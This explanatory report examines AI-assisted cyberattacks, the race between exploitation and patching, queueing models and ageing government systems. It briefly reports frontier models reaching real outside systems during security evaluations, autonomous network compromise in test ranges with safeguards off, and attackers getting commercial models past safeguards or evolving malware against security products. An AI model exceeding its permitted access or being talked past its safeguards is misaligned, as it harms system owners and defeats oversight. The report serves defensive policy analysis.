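| Old weakness | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Known vulnerability with a patch | A web server that missed its last update | Installing the patch |
| Known vulnerability in an unsupported product | A website on an abandoned version of PHP | Upgrading or replacing the product |
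| Wrong setting | A forgotten access key | Finding and correcting it |
| Weak or stolen password | The February 2026 campaign | A new password and a second login factor |
| Old flaw that nobody has found | The PHP flaw before auditors demonstrated an attack | Nothing, until somebody finds it |

Models much stronger than the February attacker's have taken the same easy routes, since even a model that can find a zero-day doesn't need one when it has a working password. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real outside systems during security evaluations. In most of these incidents the models got in by basic means, including exposed login details, as Martin's September article noted.

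Fixing most password problems is cheap compared with replacing a system, but the agency still has to find every account. Some old programs can't support a second login factor, so the agency has to put a newer login service in front of them. An agency that counts only its missing patches will overlook this work.

### How breaches began before the surge

The American telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly study of data breaches, which draws on police forces, incident responders and national cyber agencies around the world. In the 2026 edition, attackers began by exploiting a vulnerability in 31% of breaches and by using stolen login details in 13%. This was the first time in the report's 19 years that stolen login details were not the most common starting point, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*.

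A year earlier, the two routes were almost level in Verizon's data, with 2025 figures of 20% for exploited vulnerabilities and 22% for stolen login details. The 2025 report from Mandiant, an incident-response firm, already had exploitation well ahead, by 33% to 16%. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, cites both sets of figures. The two firms see different victims, so the exact percentages matter less than the fact that exploitation now leads in both firms' data.

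Verizon's 2026 data cover November 2024 to October 2025, before attackers began using AI to search for flaws on a large scale, so AI does not explain the rise in exploitation. Verizon attributes the rise to a growing number of vulnerabilities, which left organisations struggling to decide what to patch first. This supports the weak claim for hardening, since the problem was getting worse without much use of AI. The data end too early to show how the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 began.

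If every organisation in the study had installed every patch on the day of release, they would have closed the attackers' way in for at most 31% of the breaches. The true figure is lower because Verizon's category covers all exploited vulnerabilities, including zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch is available. Google counted 90 zero-days used in attacks in 2025, almost half of them in business technology.

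Some attackers would also have switched to another method. Pesoli and colleagues point out that attackers can choose whichever is easiest among known vulnerabilities, stolen passwords, exposed devices and deceiving staff. AI makes several of these easier at once. Verizon's figures record how a breach began, but a stolen password may matter later in a breach that began with a software flaw. Ransomware gangs also buy passwords from brokers. Among ransomware victims whose login details had leaked beforehand, half were attacked within 95 days of the leak.

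Hardening that combines patching with login controls, isolation and fewer systems on the internet can therefore affect a much larger share of breaches than patching alone. Verizon's figures aren't enough to calculate that share, because a second login factor stops only some uses of stolen passwords.

### Flaws that nobody knew about

The main evidence against the first step is AI's ability to find new flaws, as in the audit of PHP. Pesoli and colleagues collect several more examples from the spring of 2026. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of possible, previously unknown vulnerabilities in the major operating systems and browsers. Mozilla credited the same model with 271 bugs fixed in one Firefox release and rated 180 of them as high severity. A slightly older Anthropic model had found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in two weeks.

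Pesoli and colleagues argue that these counts are weak evidence about attacks, because turning a suspected flaw into a break-in takes several more steps. A model first reports a possible flaw. Somebody has to confirm that it is real, and then that an attacker could use it under realistic conditions. To take over a well-protected system, the attacker may have to combine several flaws and make the combination work reliably. Before AI, exploit brokers paid millions of dollars for finished exploits of this kind. One buyer's price list in 2024 offered $5 million to $7 million for a way into iPhones.

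Their model of the cost can be put in simple terms. Let *N* be the number of candidate reports, *s* the fraction that describe real security flaws, and *e* the fraction of the real flaws that an attacker could exploit. The cost of each flaw with a proven impact is then

(cost of generating reports + cost of checking them + cost of proving impact) ÷ (*N* × *s* × *e*).

Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports, 30% describe real flaws, and attackers could exploit 10% of those. That leaves 300 real flaws, of which 30 are exploitable. The average cost per exploitable flaw is then ten times the cost per real flaw, even before adding the cost of proving impact. A high count of discoveries can therefore overstate the danger.

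The same figures are worse for defenders, because an attacker needs only one of the 30, whereas the software's maintainers have to sort through all 1,000 reports and repair most of the 300. Pesoli and colleagues conclude that the near-term bottleneck is checking reports, repairing flaws and releasing the fixes. They expect AI to help defenders first, because defenders can use cheap reports, tests and draft patches. But their data are from the spring, and since then models have become much better at turning a flaw into a working attack, the step that used to keep the price high.

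noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model of that name scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark, and 39% on a version made only from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. One likely reason for the gap is that older flaws have published explanations, which the model may have seen in training. The gap supports the view that AI is most effective against old weaknesses. Even so, 39% is a high score on flaws so recent that many organisations would still be patching them.

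The outside evaluator Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra in September. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in every task on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for its predecessor. Its success at avoiding detection rose only from 51% to 52%. Irregular concluded that the model could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but had not successfully attacked fully hardened ones.

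### The AI Security Institute's hardest network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break through simulated networks, called cyber ranges, without human help. Its earlier ranges were small and weakly defended, and the designers had planted a route through them. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the spring of 2026, reports that a version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

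The institute then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network has three separately run parts and many of the protections security advisers recommend, including a dedicated computer for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that blocks suspicious programs. In its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI stresses that it planted no route through the network.

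Three OpenAI models each started on a machine connected to the network, with no login details, and tried to take control of the research part.

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No attempts | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. With twelve successes in twelve attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 78%, which is still very high for a network that the institute had expected to last much longer.

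How the models got in matters more to this question than how fast they did it. According to AISI, they formed hypotheses about the protected services, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. AISI also said the results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the AISI test bears on the second criterion.

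If AI only sped up attacks on known weaknesses, a model should have struggled in a network where nobody had left one on purpose.

### What the test network leaves out

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Most importantly, the network had automatic protection but no security staff to notice an intruder, lock an account or disconnect a machine. The test therefore cannot show whether a model would avoid detection or keep its access, and Irregular's 52% suggests that models still had trouble staying hidden. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, which limit help with hacking in public use. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that one of Windows' own protections was off for technical reasons and that the machines ran patches from before September 2026, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

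The missing patches make it harder to separate old weaknesses from new ones. If the models used a flaw that Microsoft had repaired in October, for example, they exploited a known vulnerability, even if they found it on their own. AISI claims only that it planted no route, not that every flaw the models used was previously unknown.

The institute also misconfigured the router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. In effect, they began with a foothold inside the network. The next version of the range will test attacks from outside and from inside separately. The error is relevant to the argument about old weaknesses because it happened even though specialists spent five months securing a small network and the NCSC reviewed its design. A ministry with thousands of machines will have more such errors.

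Other features made the test harder than a real attack on an old government network. Zero Energy had no real users to deceive and no legacy systems to exploit. The models had no human to steer them, and larger budgets might have improved their results. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. It calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", which seems fair for the models' skill, though not for their chances against an alert security team. GAO's experts also caution that there are no agreed criteria yet for judging how good generative AI is at attack or defence.

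### How fast the share could change

Nobody has published a measurement of how many AI-assisted attacks use old weaknesses. The NCSC's "nearly everything" is the best available estimate for autumn 2026, and it includes password problems and wrong settings, which patches do not fix.

The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) one week after that statement. The November post was about attackers who ran public tools on cheap open models or resold access, while the December post was about two of the strongest models in the world with their safeguards off, which few outsiders can use.

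OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. If Ee and Kraprayoon's eight-month lag for open-weight models holds, ordinary attackers could download a model of similar skill around July 2027. The best models will keep improving in the meantime. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, it more than triples in eight months, and models released in the weeks after the estimate beat the trend. AISI measures length by how long a human expert would need, and only six of its tasks run to eight hours or more, so the estimate is rough for the longest tasks.

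Attackers could get there sooner by using illegal resellers, persuading a commercial model to bypass its safeguards, or guiding a weaker model themselves. They could take longer if stealth remains hard, though some are already working on it. GAO describes an attacker who in June 2026 used several AI agents to search published security research for new techniques and to test malicious code against security products until it evaded them.

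However, attackers who can exploit new flaws may not bother while old weaknesses still work, because those remain the easiest way in. A tool that searches exhaustively will usually find an old weakness in a neglected network. An agency with unsupported servers and shared passwords should expect familiar attacks for years, even after zero-days become easy to obtain. An agency that has fixed those problems will probably face attacks on new flaws sooner. The share of attacks that use old weaknesses therefore depends partly on how well hardening goes, and a fall in that share could be a sign of success.

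When defenders find a new flaw first, it too becomes a known vulnerability once the product's maker publishes a patch. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers hidden flaws in quick succession, The Record reported. By November the makers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, were patching more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. For a government that uses common products, many of the new flaws AI finds will arrive as updates to install.

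The claim that AI mainly speeds up attacks on old weaknesses does not hold for software that only one ministry uses. Researchers look for flaws in Firefox and PHP because millions of people depend on them. Few outside researchers look for flaws in a pension agency's own program, so an attacker who finds one has a zero-day that may last for years. The program's code is usually not public, which makes flaws harder for attackers to find and gives the agency a chance to search it first. Britain has begun to do this with an AI-assisted project called DROMOS. Planned as a four-week pilot, it found hundreds of possible security problems in live government systems, some of them critical. Somebody still has to check each one and repair the real ones.

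The NCSC's longer-term forecasts were never based on old weaknesses alone. In its assessment of the threat to 2027, the NCSC said that AI would almost certainly increase attacks on systems without current patches, and that the most significant development would probably be AI's help in finding and exploiting flaws. The annual review said an AI-powered ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure was highly likely by 2028.

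The kind of advice the NCSC gives has hardly changed. After the Zero Energy result, it told organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, none of this was new except the speed. The NCSC also considered any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.

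## How does the race between attackers and patching work?

When a software maker releases a patch, agencies race to install it before attackers use the flaw. The NCSC wants organisations to patch within hours. Simple probability shows how much that speed helps and at what point patching faster stops helping.

### Two random clocks

Suppose both times are random, and that neither event becomes more or less likely the longer a flaw stays open. Let *m* be the mean time to patch and *T* the mean time until attackers exploit the flaw, both in days. Patches then arrive at a rate of 1/*m* per day and exploits at a rate of 1/*T*. The chance that the exploit comes first is its share of the two rates added together:

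(1/*T*) ÷ (1/*T* + 1/*m*) = *m* ÷ (*m* + *T*)

If an agency takes 60 days on average to patch a flaw and attackers take 180 to exploit it, attackers will exploit 60 ÷ 240, or 25%, of flaws before they are patched. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 20 days and the agency still takes 60, that share rises to 60 ÷ 80, or 75%. If the agency speeds up to 14 days, the share falls to 41%. At three days, the tightest deadline US federal guidance sets, it falls to 13%.

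The odds depend only on the ratio of the two times. When attackers become nine times faster, the agency has to patch nine times faster (in a little under seven days) to get back to 25%.

The formula also covers isolation, which lengthens *T* instead of shortening *m*. An agency that can't patch in less than 60 days can still lower the chance from 75% back to 25% by isolating the system enough that attackers need 180 days again. An unsupported product will never get a patch, so *m* becomes the time until the agency replaces it. If that takes three years, isolation has to hold attackers off for nine years on average to keep the chance at 25%.

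### Flaws that attackers use before a fix exists

With a zero-day, the agency has lost before its clock starts. Let *z* be the share of exploited flaws that attackers use before there is a patch. The chance that attackers come first is then

*z* + (1 − *z*) × *m* ÷ (*m* + *T*)

With *z* at 29%, an agency that patches in three days still loses the race for about 38% of flaws when attackers need 20 days.

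| Mean time to patch | Attackers take 180 days, no zero-days | Attackers take 20 days, no zero-days | Attackers take 20 days, 29% zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 25% | 75% | 82% |
| 14 days | 7% | 41% | 58% |
| 3 days | 2% | 13% | 38% |

About three quarters of that 38% consists of zero-days, which faster patching can't touch. Patching instantly would still leave 29%.

These percentages apply only to the very few flaws that attackers ever exploit. The published data record the first known attack anywhere in the world, and most ministries will be attacked later than that or not at all, so the percentages don't show a particular ministry's chance of a break-in.

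### Where the 29% comes from

*State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 884 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in 2025. For 28.96% of them, the evidence dated from the day the CVE was published or earlier, up from 23.6% in 2024. The data come from VulnCheck, a security company that keeps its own list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack.

VulnCheck therefore measures time from a CVE's publication, which approximates when defenders learn of the flaw, but the formula needs time measured from the patch's release. Garrity notes that not all of these cases were zero-days, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) quotes his warning that the real picture is more complex than the CVE date suggests. So 29% is a rough value for *z*.

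Mandiant, which Google owns, measures from the release of the patch and finds a much higher share. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* (2024) reports that attackers had used 97 of the 138 exploited flaws in Mandiant's 2023 study, or 70%, before a patch existed. At 70%, the agency that patches in three days loses 74% of its races instead of 38%.

Much of the gap probably comes from which flaws each company counts. Mandiant's 138 were those with reliable dates, though some of those dates were estimates, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*. VulnCheck's 884 came from 518 vendors and included many add-ons for the website software WordPress. At the other extreme, Flashpoint's *N-Day Vulnerability Trends* puts flaws that attackers exploited only after disclosure at more than 80% of the total over four years, which leaves less than 20% for *z*. A finance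 ministry that runs large business systems and attracts spies may be closer to Mandiant's sample, while a small council with a WordPress site may be closer to VulnCheck's.

We can learn little about unsupported software from any of these figures. Mandiant excludes end-of-life products from its count of zero-days, according to *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum.

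### Why a mean of minus seven days is misleading

Mandiant's mean time to exploit, also measured from the patch, was 63 days in 2018, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and five days in 2023. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts it at −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means exploitation came before the patch on average.

Patching can still be worthwhile when the mean time from patch to exploitation is negative. Suppose attackers exploit seven of ten flaws 30 days before the patch and the other three 47 days after it. The mean is about −7 days, but an agency has more than six weeks to patch those three. The mean combines *z* and *T*, and an agency needs to know them separately to set a patching policy.

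Help Net Security reported that zero-days were one reason for the drop from 32 days to five in 2023, because attackers used them far more often than flaws that already had patches. But the number of zero-days did not keep rising as the mean fell below zero. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) at Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

### How fast attackers are now

VulnCheck's later report, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), found 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026. Attackers had used 23% of them by the day of publication, and the median time from publication to known exploitation was 80 days, down from 120 days in 2025. If that median covers all 495 and attackers began exploiting the remaining flaws at a constant rate, a rough estimate of *T* is 190 days, against about 340 in 2025.

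With *T* at 190 days and *z* at 23%, an agency that patches in 60 days loses about 42% of its races. Patching in 14 days lowers that to 29%, and patching in three days lowers it to 25%. So by early 2026, going from two months to two weeks helped a lot, while going from two weeks to three days added little. But if attackers get much faster and *T* falls to 20 days, going from two weeks to three days would cut the loss rate by about 20 percentage points.

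Mandiant's 2023 study suggests a shorter *T*. When attackers first exploited a flaw after its patch came out, they most often did so within a month, and nearly always within six months. If "nearly always" means 95% of the time, a constant rate of exploitation gives a mean of about 60 days. Flashpoint's average time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 745 days in 2020 to 44 in 2025. Part of that fall may be an artefact. If Flashpoint groups flaws by year of disclosure, the 2025 flaws are too recent for anyone to have exploited them 745 days after disclosure.

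The fastest attacks already take far less time than these averages. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 campaign against newly disclosed flaws in PaperCut, a print-management program. The attacker used hundreds of AI agents to write, test and run exploits, and was running code on a victim's machine in under four hours. The campaign compromised at least 440 servers in 48 countries. If four hours became the average, an agency that took three days to patch would lose 95% of its races, and only isolating the system or blocking the attack would give it a good chance.

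Using VulnCheck data, Garrity found that attackers exploited about 200 vulnerabilities within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. Over the same half-year, published CVEs rose by 45% but newly exploited ones by only 10%. But Rapid7 (2026), which looked only at severe new flaws, found that the number under confirmed attack doubled in 2025, from 71 to 146. The VulnCheck data end in June, before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC reported in the autumn. Tenable finds that organisations are taking longer to patch flaws that attackers already use.

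### Flaws that wait in a queue

The formula treats each flaw separately, as if someone were always free to work on it, but real teams have a backlog. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can describe that backlog, and several groups applied it to patching in 2026.

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models open flaws as a queue. A flaw joins the queue when someone creates or discovers it, and leaves when staff patch it or an attacker exploits it. In the simplest version of the model, patching capacity is fixed, but the number of successful attacks grows with the length of the queue because every open flaw is another target.

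Spare patching capacity greatly reduces exploitation in this model, because a team that is always busy can't work off the bunches of flaws that arrive together. When 100 flaws arrived per unit of time and staff could patch 100, attackers exploited 6.79 per unit of time. When Yun and colleagues doubled the patching capacity, that figure fell to 0.29. When they cut capacity well below the arrival rate, attackers exploited most flaws before staff could patch them.

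In the model's starting case, 5 flaws arrive per unit of time and staff can patch 2.5. If AI speeds up both attackers and patching fourfold, the backlog stays the same, but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per unit of time. If it speeds up only the attackers, the backlog roughly doubles and exploits rise to 13.23.

| | Flaws arriving | Patching capacity | Exploits, as published | Arrivals minus capacity |
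|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.06 | 2.5 |
| AI on both sides | 20 | 10 | 8.24 | 10 |
| AI for attackers only | 20 | 2.5 | 13.23 | 17.5 |

The published exploit numbers look somewhat low. In a steady state, flaws must be patched or exploited as fast as they arrive. If 5 arrive and at most 2.5 are patched, attackers must exploit at least 2.5, but the published figure is 2.06. The last column corrects this. The main result still holds after the correction, with exploits rising fourfold when both sides have AI and about sevenfold when only attackers do.

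Exploits rise fourfold because Yun and colleagues assume that AI quadruples the number of flaws arriving as well as the speed of attackers and patchers. Attackers win the same share of races, but there are four times as many races. If arrivals stayed at 5 while attackers and patchers both became four times faster, staff could patch 10 flaws per unit of time and would have capacity to spare. Exploits in the same model would then fall to about 0.1.

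So the pessimistic conclusion depends on whether AI increases the number of flaws agencies have to fix. The 45% rise in published CVEs suggests that it does, though so far by much less than a factor of four. The result also suggests that AI patching tools help most when they let agencies fix flaws faster than new ones arrive, not when they only help agencies keep pace with attackers.

### Why finding and fixing need to stay in balance

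Cosandal and colleagues add two features. Defenders have to discover a flaw before they can patch it, and attackers attract more attackers, for example when word of an easy target spreads. They call this a queue of branching processes, because the group of attackers targeting each flaw can branch and grow while the flaw remains unpatched.

Defenders and attackers also race to discover flaws. If defenders find flaws at a rate *d* and attackers at a rate *a*, defenders find a given flaw first with probability *d* ÷ (*d* + *a*). This is the earlier formula written with rates instead of times.

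The result that matters most is a condition for stability. The model has three rates:

- the growth rate of the attackers around a flaw, which is the rate at which each one draws in others minus the rate at which they finish and leave
- the rate at which defenders discover flaws
- the effective patching rate, which is the number of flaws staff can patch per unit of time minus the number of new ones

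The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the attacker growth rate is below both the discovery rate and the effective patching rate. The chance that a flaw is still open shrinks steadily over time, but the number of attackers exploiting it grows. If that number grows faster than the chance shrinks, the few flaws that stay open for a very long time collect so many exploits that the average becomes infinite. No real agency suffers infinitely many break-ins, and Cosandal and colleagues also analyse a version in which attackers lose interest. The condition is more useful as a warning that the average will rise sharply as attacker growth approaches the lower of the two rates.

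In their example, attacker growth is 0.15, discovery is 0.25 and effective patching is 0.20, and each flaw attracts 34 exploits on average. Doubling the abilities of both sides raises attacker growth to 0.55, discovery to 0.50 and effective patching to 1.20. Patching is then more than fast enough, but discovery is slower than attacker growth, so the average number of exploits per flaw becomes unbounded.

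That result assumes that AI draws attackers in twice as fast but doesn't change how long they take to finish and leave, so the number of attackers grows nearly four times as fast. If AI also made them finish twice as fast, attacker growth would be only 0.30 and the average would fall to about 7 exploits per flaw. Nobody has measured which assumption is closer to the truth.

The advice on budgets is more reliable. Cosandal and colleagues prove that the best way to split a fixed budget is to make the discovery rate equal to the effective patching rate. In the doubled example, moving some effort from patching to discovery, with the same total, reduces the average from unbounded to about 4. The proof assumes that a unit of discovery costs as much as a unit of patching, which an agency would have to check. Equifax's forgotten application is an example of an imbalance between discovery and patching.

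### When discovery outruns repair

AI has made it easier to find flaws, and an agency that scans its own code will soon have a long list of them to repair. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models this backlog in a network of connected systems. The backlog stays under control only if, over time, findings that need action arrive more slowly than staff can repair them. For example, an agency that receives 20 such findings a month and can repair 50 can keep up until the number it receives rises 2.5-fold, after which its backlog grows every month.

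Old software contains undiscovered flaws, and an AI scan can reveal many of them at once, causing a temporary surge in patching. New code, updates and changed settings also keep adding flaws, so that source of work never ends. An agency with a lot of old code and few changes may face one very bad year, while one that releases new code every week needs permanent patching capacity.

Overload also makes staff worse at choosing which flaws to fix first. In Faghani's model, staff sort findings well until more arrive than they can assess. After that, they sort less well, and dangerous flaws wait behind harmless ones. The usual signals are also weak guides to which flaws attackers will use. In Mandiant's 2023 data, 72% of flaws with public exploit code and 58% of flaws with media coverage had no known attacks.

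The dangerous period for a flaw is the repair time minus the time attackers need to write an exploit, so attackers also gain when overload slows repairs. If repair takes 30 days and writing an exploit takes 20, the flaw is dangerous for 10 days. If AI halves the attackers' time, the dangerous period doubles to 20 days, even though the agency is no slower.

Faghani then simulated 260 connected systems in which AI had made discovery eight times faster. He tried doubling repair capacity and partly isolating the systems by weakening the links between them by 60%. His measure of how far a break-in spread was 0.84 with neither remedy, 0.79 with isolation, 0.59 with doubled repair capacity, and 0.55 with both. Faghani writes in the summary that isolation can work better than faster repair in networks built around a few central systems, but in this simulation of such a network, faster repair worked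 better. He also assumed the settings rather than measuring them. The simulation supports doing both, but gives little guidance on which to do first.

Data on real attacks suggest that a large number of newly discovered flaws is less dangerous than its size implies. Garrity checked 1,061 vulnerabilities that AI had helped to find against VulnCheck's list of exploited vulnerabilities. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for other flaws. Of the more than 23,000 findings that Anthropic reported, 126 had become published CVEs and attackers had used one. These counts could rise, because attack tools may improve and exploitation often comes months or years after publication. For now, an agency that can identify the one or two flaws in a hundred that attackers are likely to use can delay patching most of the others.

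### Where real agencies differ from the models

Agencies often patch during scheduled outages, which is riskier than the average delay suggests. If patches take 14 days on average and attackers take 20, the race formula gives attackers a 41% chance of winning. But the formula assumes that some patches go in on the first day and others much later. An agency that installs every patch exactly 14 days after release loses 50% of its races.

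Some repairs take extremely long. Yun and colleagues studied more than 4,400 flaws in 260 open-source projects and found far more very long repair times than a constant repair rate would produce. Those times cover only how long developers took to write fixes, and agencies then take more time to install them. When some repairs take this long, the average repair time is a poor guide to risk. Suppose an agency patches 90% of its flaws in three days on average and can never patch the rest, because they are in unsupported products. Against attackers who take 20 days, it loses 22% of its races. Halving the patching time for the first group cuts this to 16%, while patching the unsupported products as fast as the others cuts it to 13%.

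Attack timing also depends on patch timing, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was and attacks cluster in the days after its release. Patching within the first week therefore helps more than the constant-rate formula implies, and cutting the delay from 60 days to 30 helps less. If a patch is faulty, defenders have to install another one, as happened with PHP in October.

Some flaws are much harder to exploit than others. Help Net Security describes a flaw in a WordPress payments add-on that attackers exploited soon after code for it appeared, because the attack was simple and easy to automate. A flaw in Fortinet's firewall software also got immediate attention and public exploit code, but attackers took much longer to exploit it because they had to get past several built-in protections. An agency that assumed the same *T* for both would patch the WordPress flaw too slowly and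 rush the Fortinet patch more than necessary. AI may narrow the difference by making hard exploits easier to write.

The queueing models also assume that managers can shift effort freely. Yun and colleagues trained a program to raise and lower the patching rate as the backlog changed. In a simulation on the open-source data, the program cut the average number of open flaws by more than 90% on the same maintenance budget. A ministry can't shift effort this way if it needs a supplier's permission to touch a server or has only one person who understands it.

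One input the models need, the number of people actually repairing flaws, is easier to obtain. Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal (2026), in *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing*, estimated it using only the dates when tickets opened and closed. Their estimates were 91 to 96% accurate at a global logistics company and in open-source projects. An auditor could apply the same method to a ministry's tickets to find out whether it can repair flaws as fast as they arrive. The tickets would not show how many of those flaws attackers had exploited, because the data used for these estimates don't record exploitation.

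## How old and exposed are government computer systems?

Faster patching cannot help a system whose maker has stopped writing patches, so its benefit to a government depends partly on how many such systems the government runs. Auditors in the United States and Britain have tried to count them, but neither government has a complete list. US federal agencies run critical systems up to 60 years old, and British departments lacked fully funded plans to fix about half of their known legacy systems.

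### Eleven American systems

For an audit that ran from January 2024 to July 2025, GAO asked each of the 24 major federal agencies to name the three legacy systems it most needed to modernise. The agencies named 69. GAO scored each system on 16 attributes, including age, programming language, vendor support, security risk and running costs. *Information Technology* (2025) lists the 11 highest-scoring systems by number because GAO considered their names too sensitive to publish.

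| Agency | Age in years | Still supported by makers | Outdated language | Planned end of modernisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | 41 | Yes | Yes | 2031 |
| Commerce | 30 | Partly unknown | No | Dates for part of the work |
| Defense | 60 | Yes | Yes | No plan |
| Energy | 25 | Yes | Yes | No plan |
| Health and Human Services | 55 | Yes | Yes | Dates for part of the work |
| Homeland Security | 30 | No | No | September 2026 |
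| Interior | 23 | No | Yes | August 2027 |
| Transportation | 31 | No | Yes | 2030 |
| Treasury | 59 | Yes | Yes | Dates for part of the work |
| Treasury | 51 | Yes | Yes | Dates for part of the work |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 51 | No | No | December 2028 |

Seven of the 11 systems had known vulnerabilities. The Environmental Protection Agency's system uses obsolete hardware, and the agency cannot remove the vulnerabilities without modernising it. The agency planned to finish modernising the system more than three years after the audit, and until then it can only limit who has access.

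Both Treasury systems run on COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, and on assembly code, which programmers write for one type of processor. Fewer and fewer people know either. The Internal Revenue Service, the Treasury's tax collection agency, has used its main taxpayer databases since the 1960s, according to *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* by the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns on tax policy.

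GAO made a similar list of ten systems in June 2019. By February 2025, agencies had finished modernising three of them. FedScoop reported that the three belonged to the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Defense Department. The Defense Department also has the oldest system on the 2025 list, and had started modernising it without a documented plan.

Agencies expected to finish four of the other seven within a few years and two in five years or more, and had no date for the last one. At the pace of 2019 to 2025, finishing all seven would take until about 2038. In a podcast from GAO (2025), Kevin Walsh, who directs its work on federal IT, said the government had been "kicking this can down the road".

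The list cannot show how many legacy systems the government has. An agency with 50 bad systems could still name only three, so the 24 agencies could name at most 72 in total. Agencies also could name only systems they knew about, so a list like this would have missed Equifax's forgotten application.

For nearly a decade, GAO has been asking for a wider search for legacy systems. It recommended that the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies' spending for the president, direct agencies to identify the legacy systems they need to modernise, but the office had not done so by July 2025. GAO then suggested that Congress require modernisation plans for the systems already identified as most in need, but Congress had not acted by February 2026.

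The Legacy IT Reduction Act, a Senate bill first introduced in 2022, would have required agencies to list their legacy systems as well as plan their replacement. A law that required only replacement plans would help with the 11 systems GAO found, but not with the ones nobody has reported.

### Britain's 28%

Britain has tried to measure how common legacy systems are across government. The best-known figure comes from the *State of digital government review* (2025) by DSIT, then the department responsible for digital government. The review estimated that 28% of systems in central government departments were legacy in 2024, up from 26% in 2023. The share in individual bodies ranged from about 10% to 60% in central government, 10% to 50% in NHS hospital trusts and 10% to 70% in police forces.

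The National Audit Office, which audits central government for Parliament, published *Government cyber resilience* (2025) a week later. It reported that departments had at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024. Departments rated 63 of these red, meaning that serious problems were both likely and damaging. They had no fully funded plan to fix 120 of the 228.

The figure of 28% appears in three different places in these two reports, which makes it easy to misquote.

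| Figure | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | Share of central government systems that are legacy | DSIT |
| 28% (63 of 228) | Share of reported legacy systems rated red | National Audit Office |
| 28% | Share of red-rated legacy systems with no money for repairs | DSIT |
| 53% (120 of 228) | Share of reported legacy systems without a fully funded plan | National Audit Office |

DSIT's headline 28% is an average of the shares organisations reported for themselves, which can differ from the share of all systems that are legacy. Suppose one department has 1,000 systems, 60% of them legacy, and another has 100 systems, 10% of them legacy. The average of the two shares is 35%, but 610 of the 1,100 systems, or 55%, are legacy. The true share could be well above 28% if large departments have older systems than small ones, or lower if they have newer ones.

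DSIT's 28% estimate covered central government, but in February 2026 the minister Ian Murray told Parliament that 28% of public sector systems were legacy, according to *Government Departments* (2026) on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers. DSIT's own ranges for police forces and hospitals show how uncertain a single figure for the public sector would be.

A later count does not fit easily with the 28% figure. Dunton (2025), in *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*, reports that by January 2025, 28 organisations had identified 319 legacy systems and rated about a quarter of them red. If those 319 made up 28% of the organisations' systems, each organisation would have only about 40 systems on average, or about 1,140 in total. That seems low for bodies of this size, so the lists probably leave out many legacy systems, unless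 the percentage is too high.

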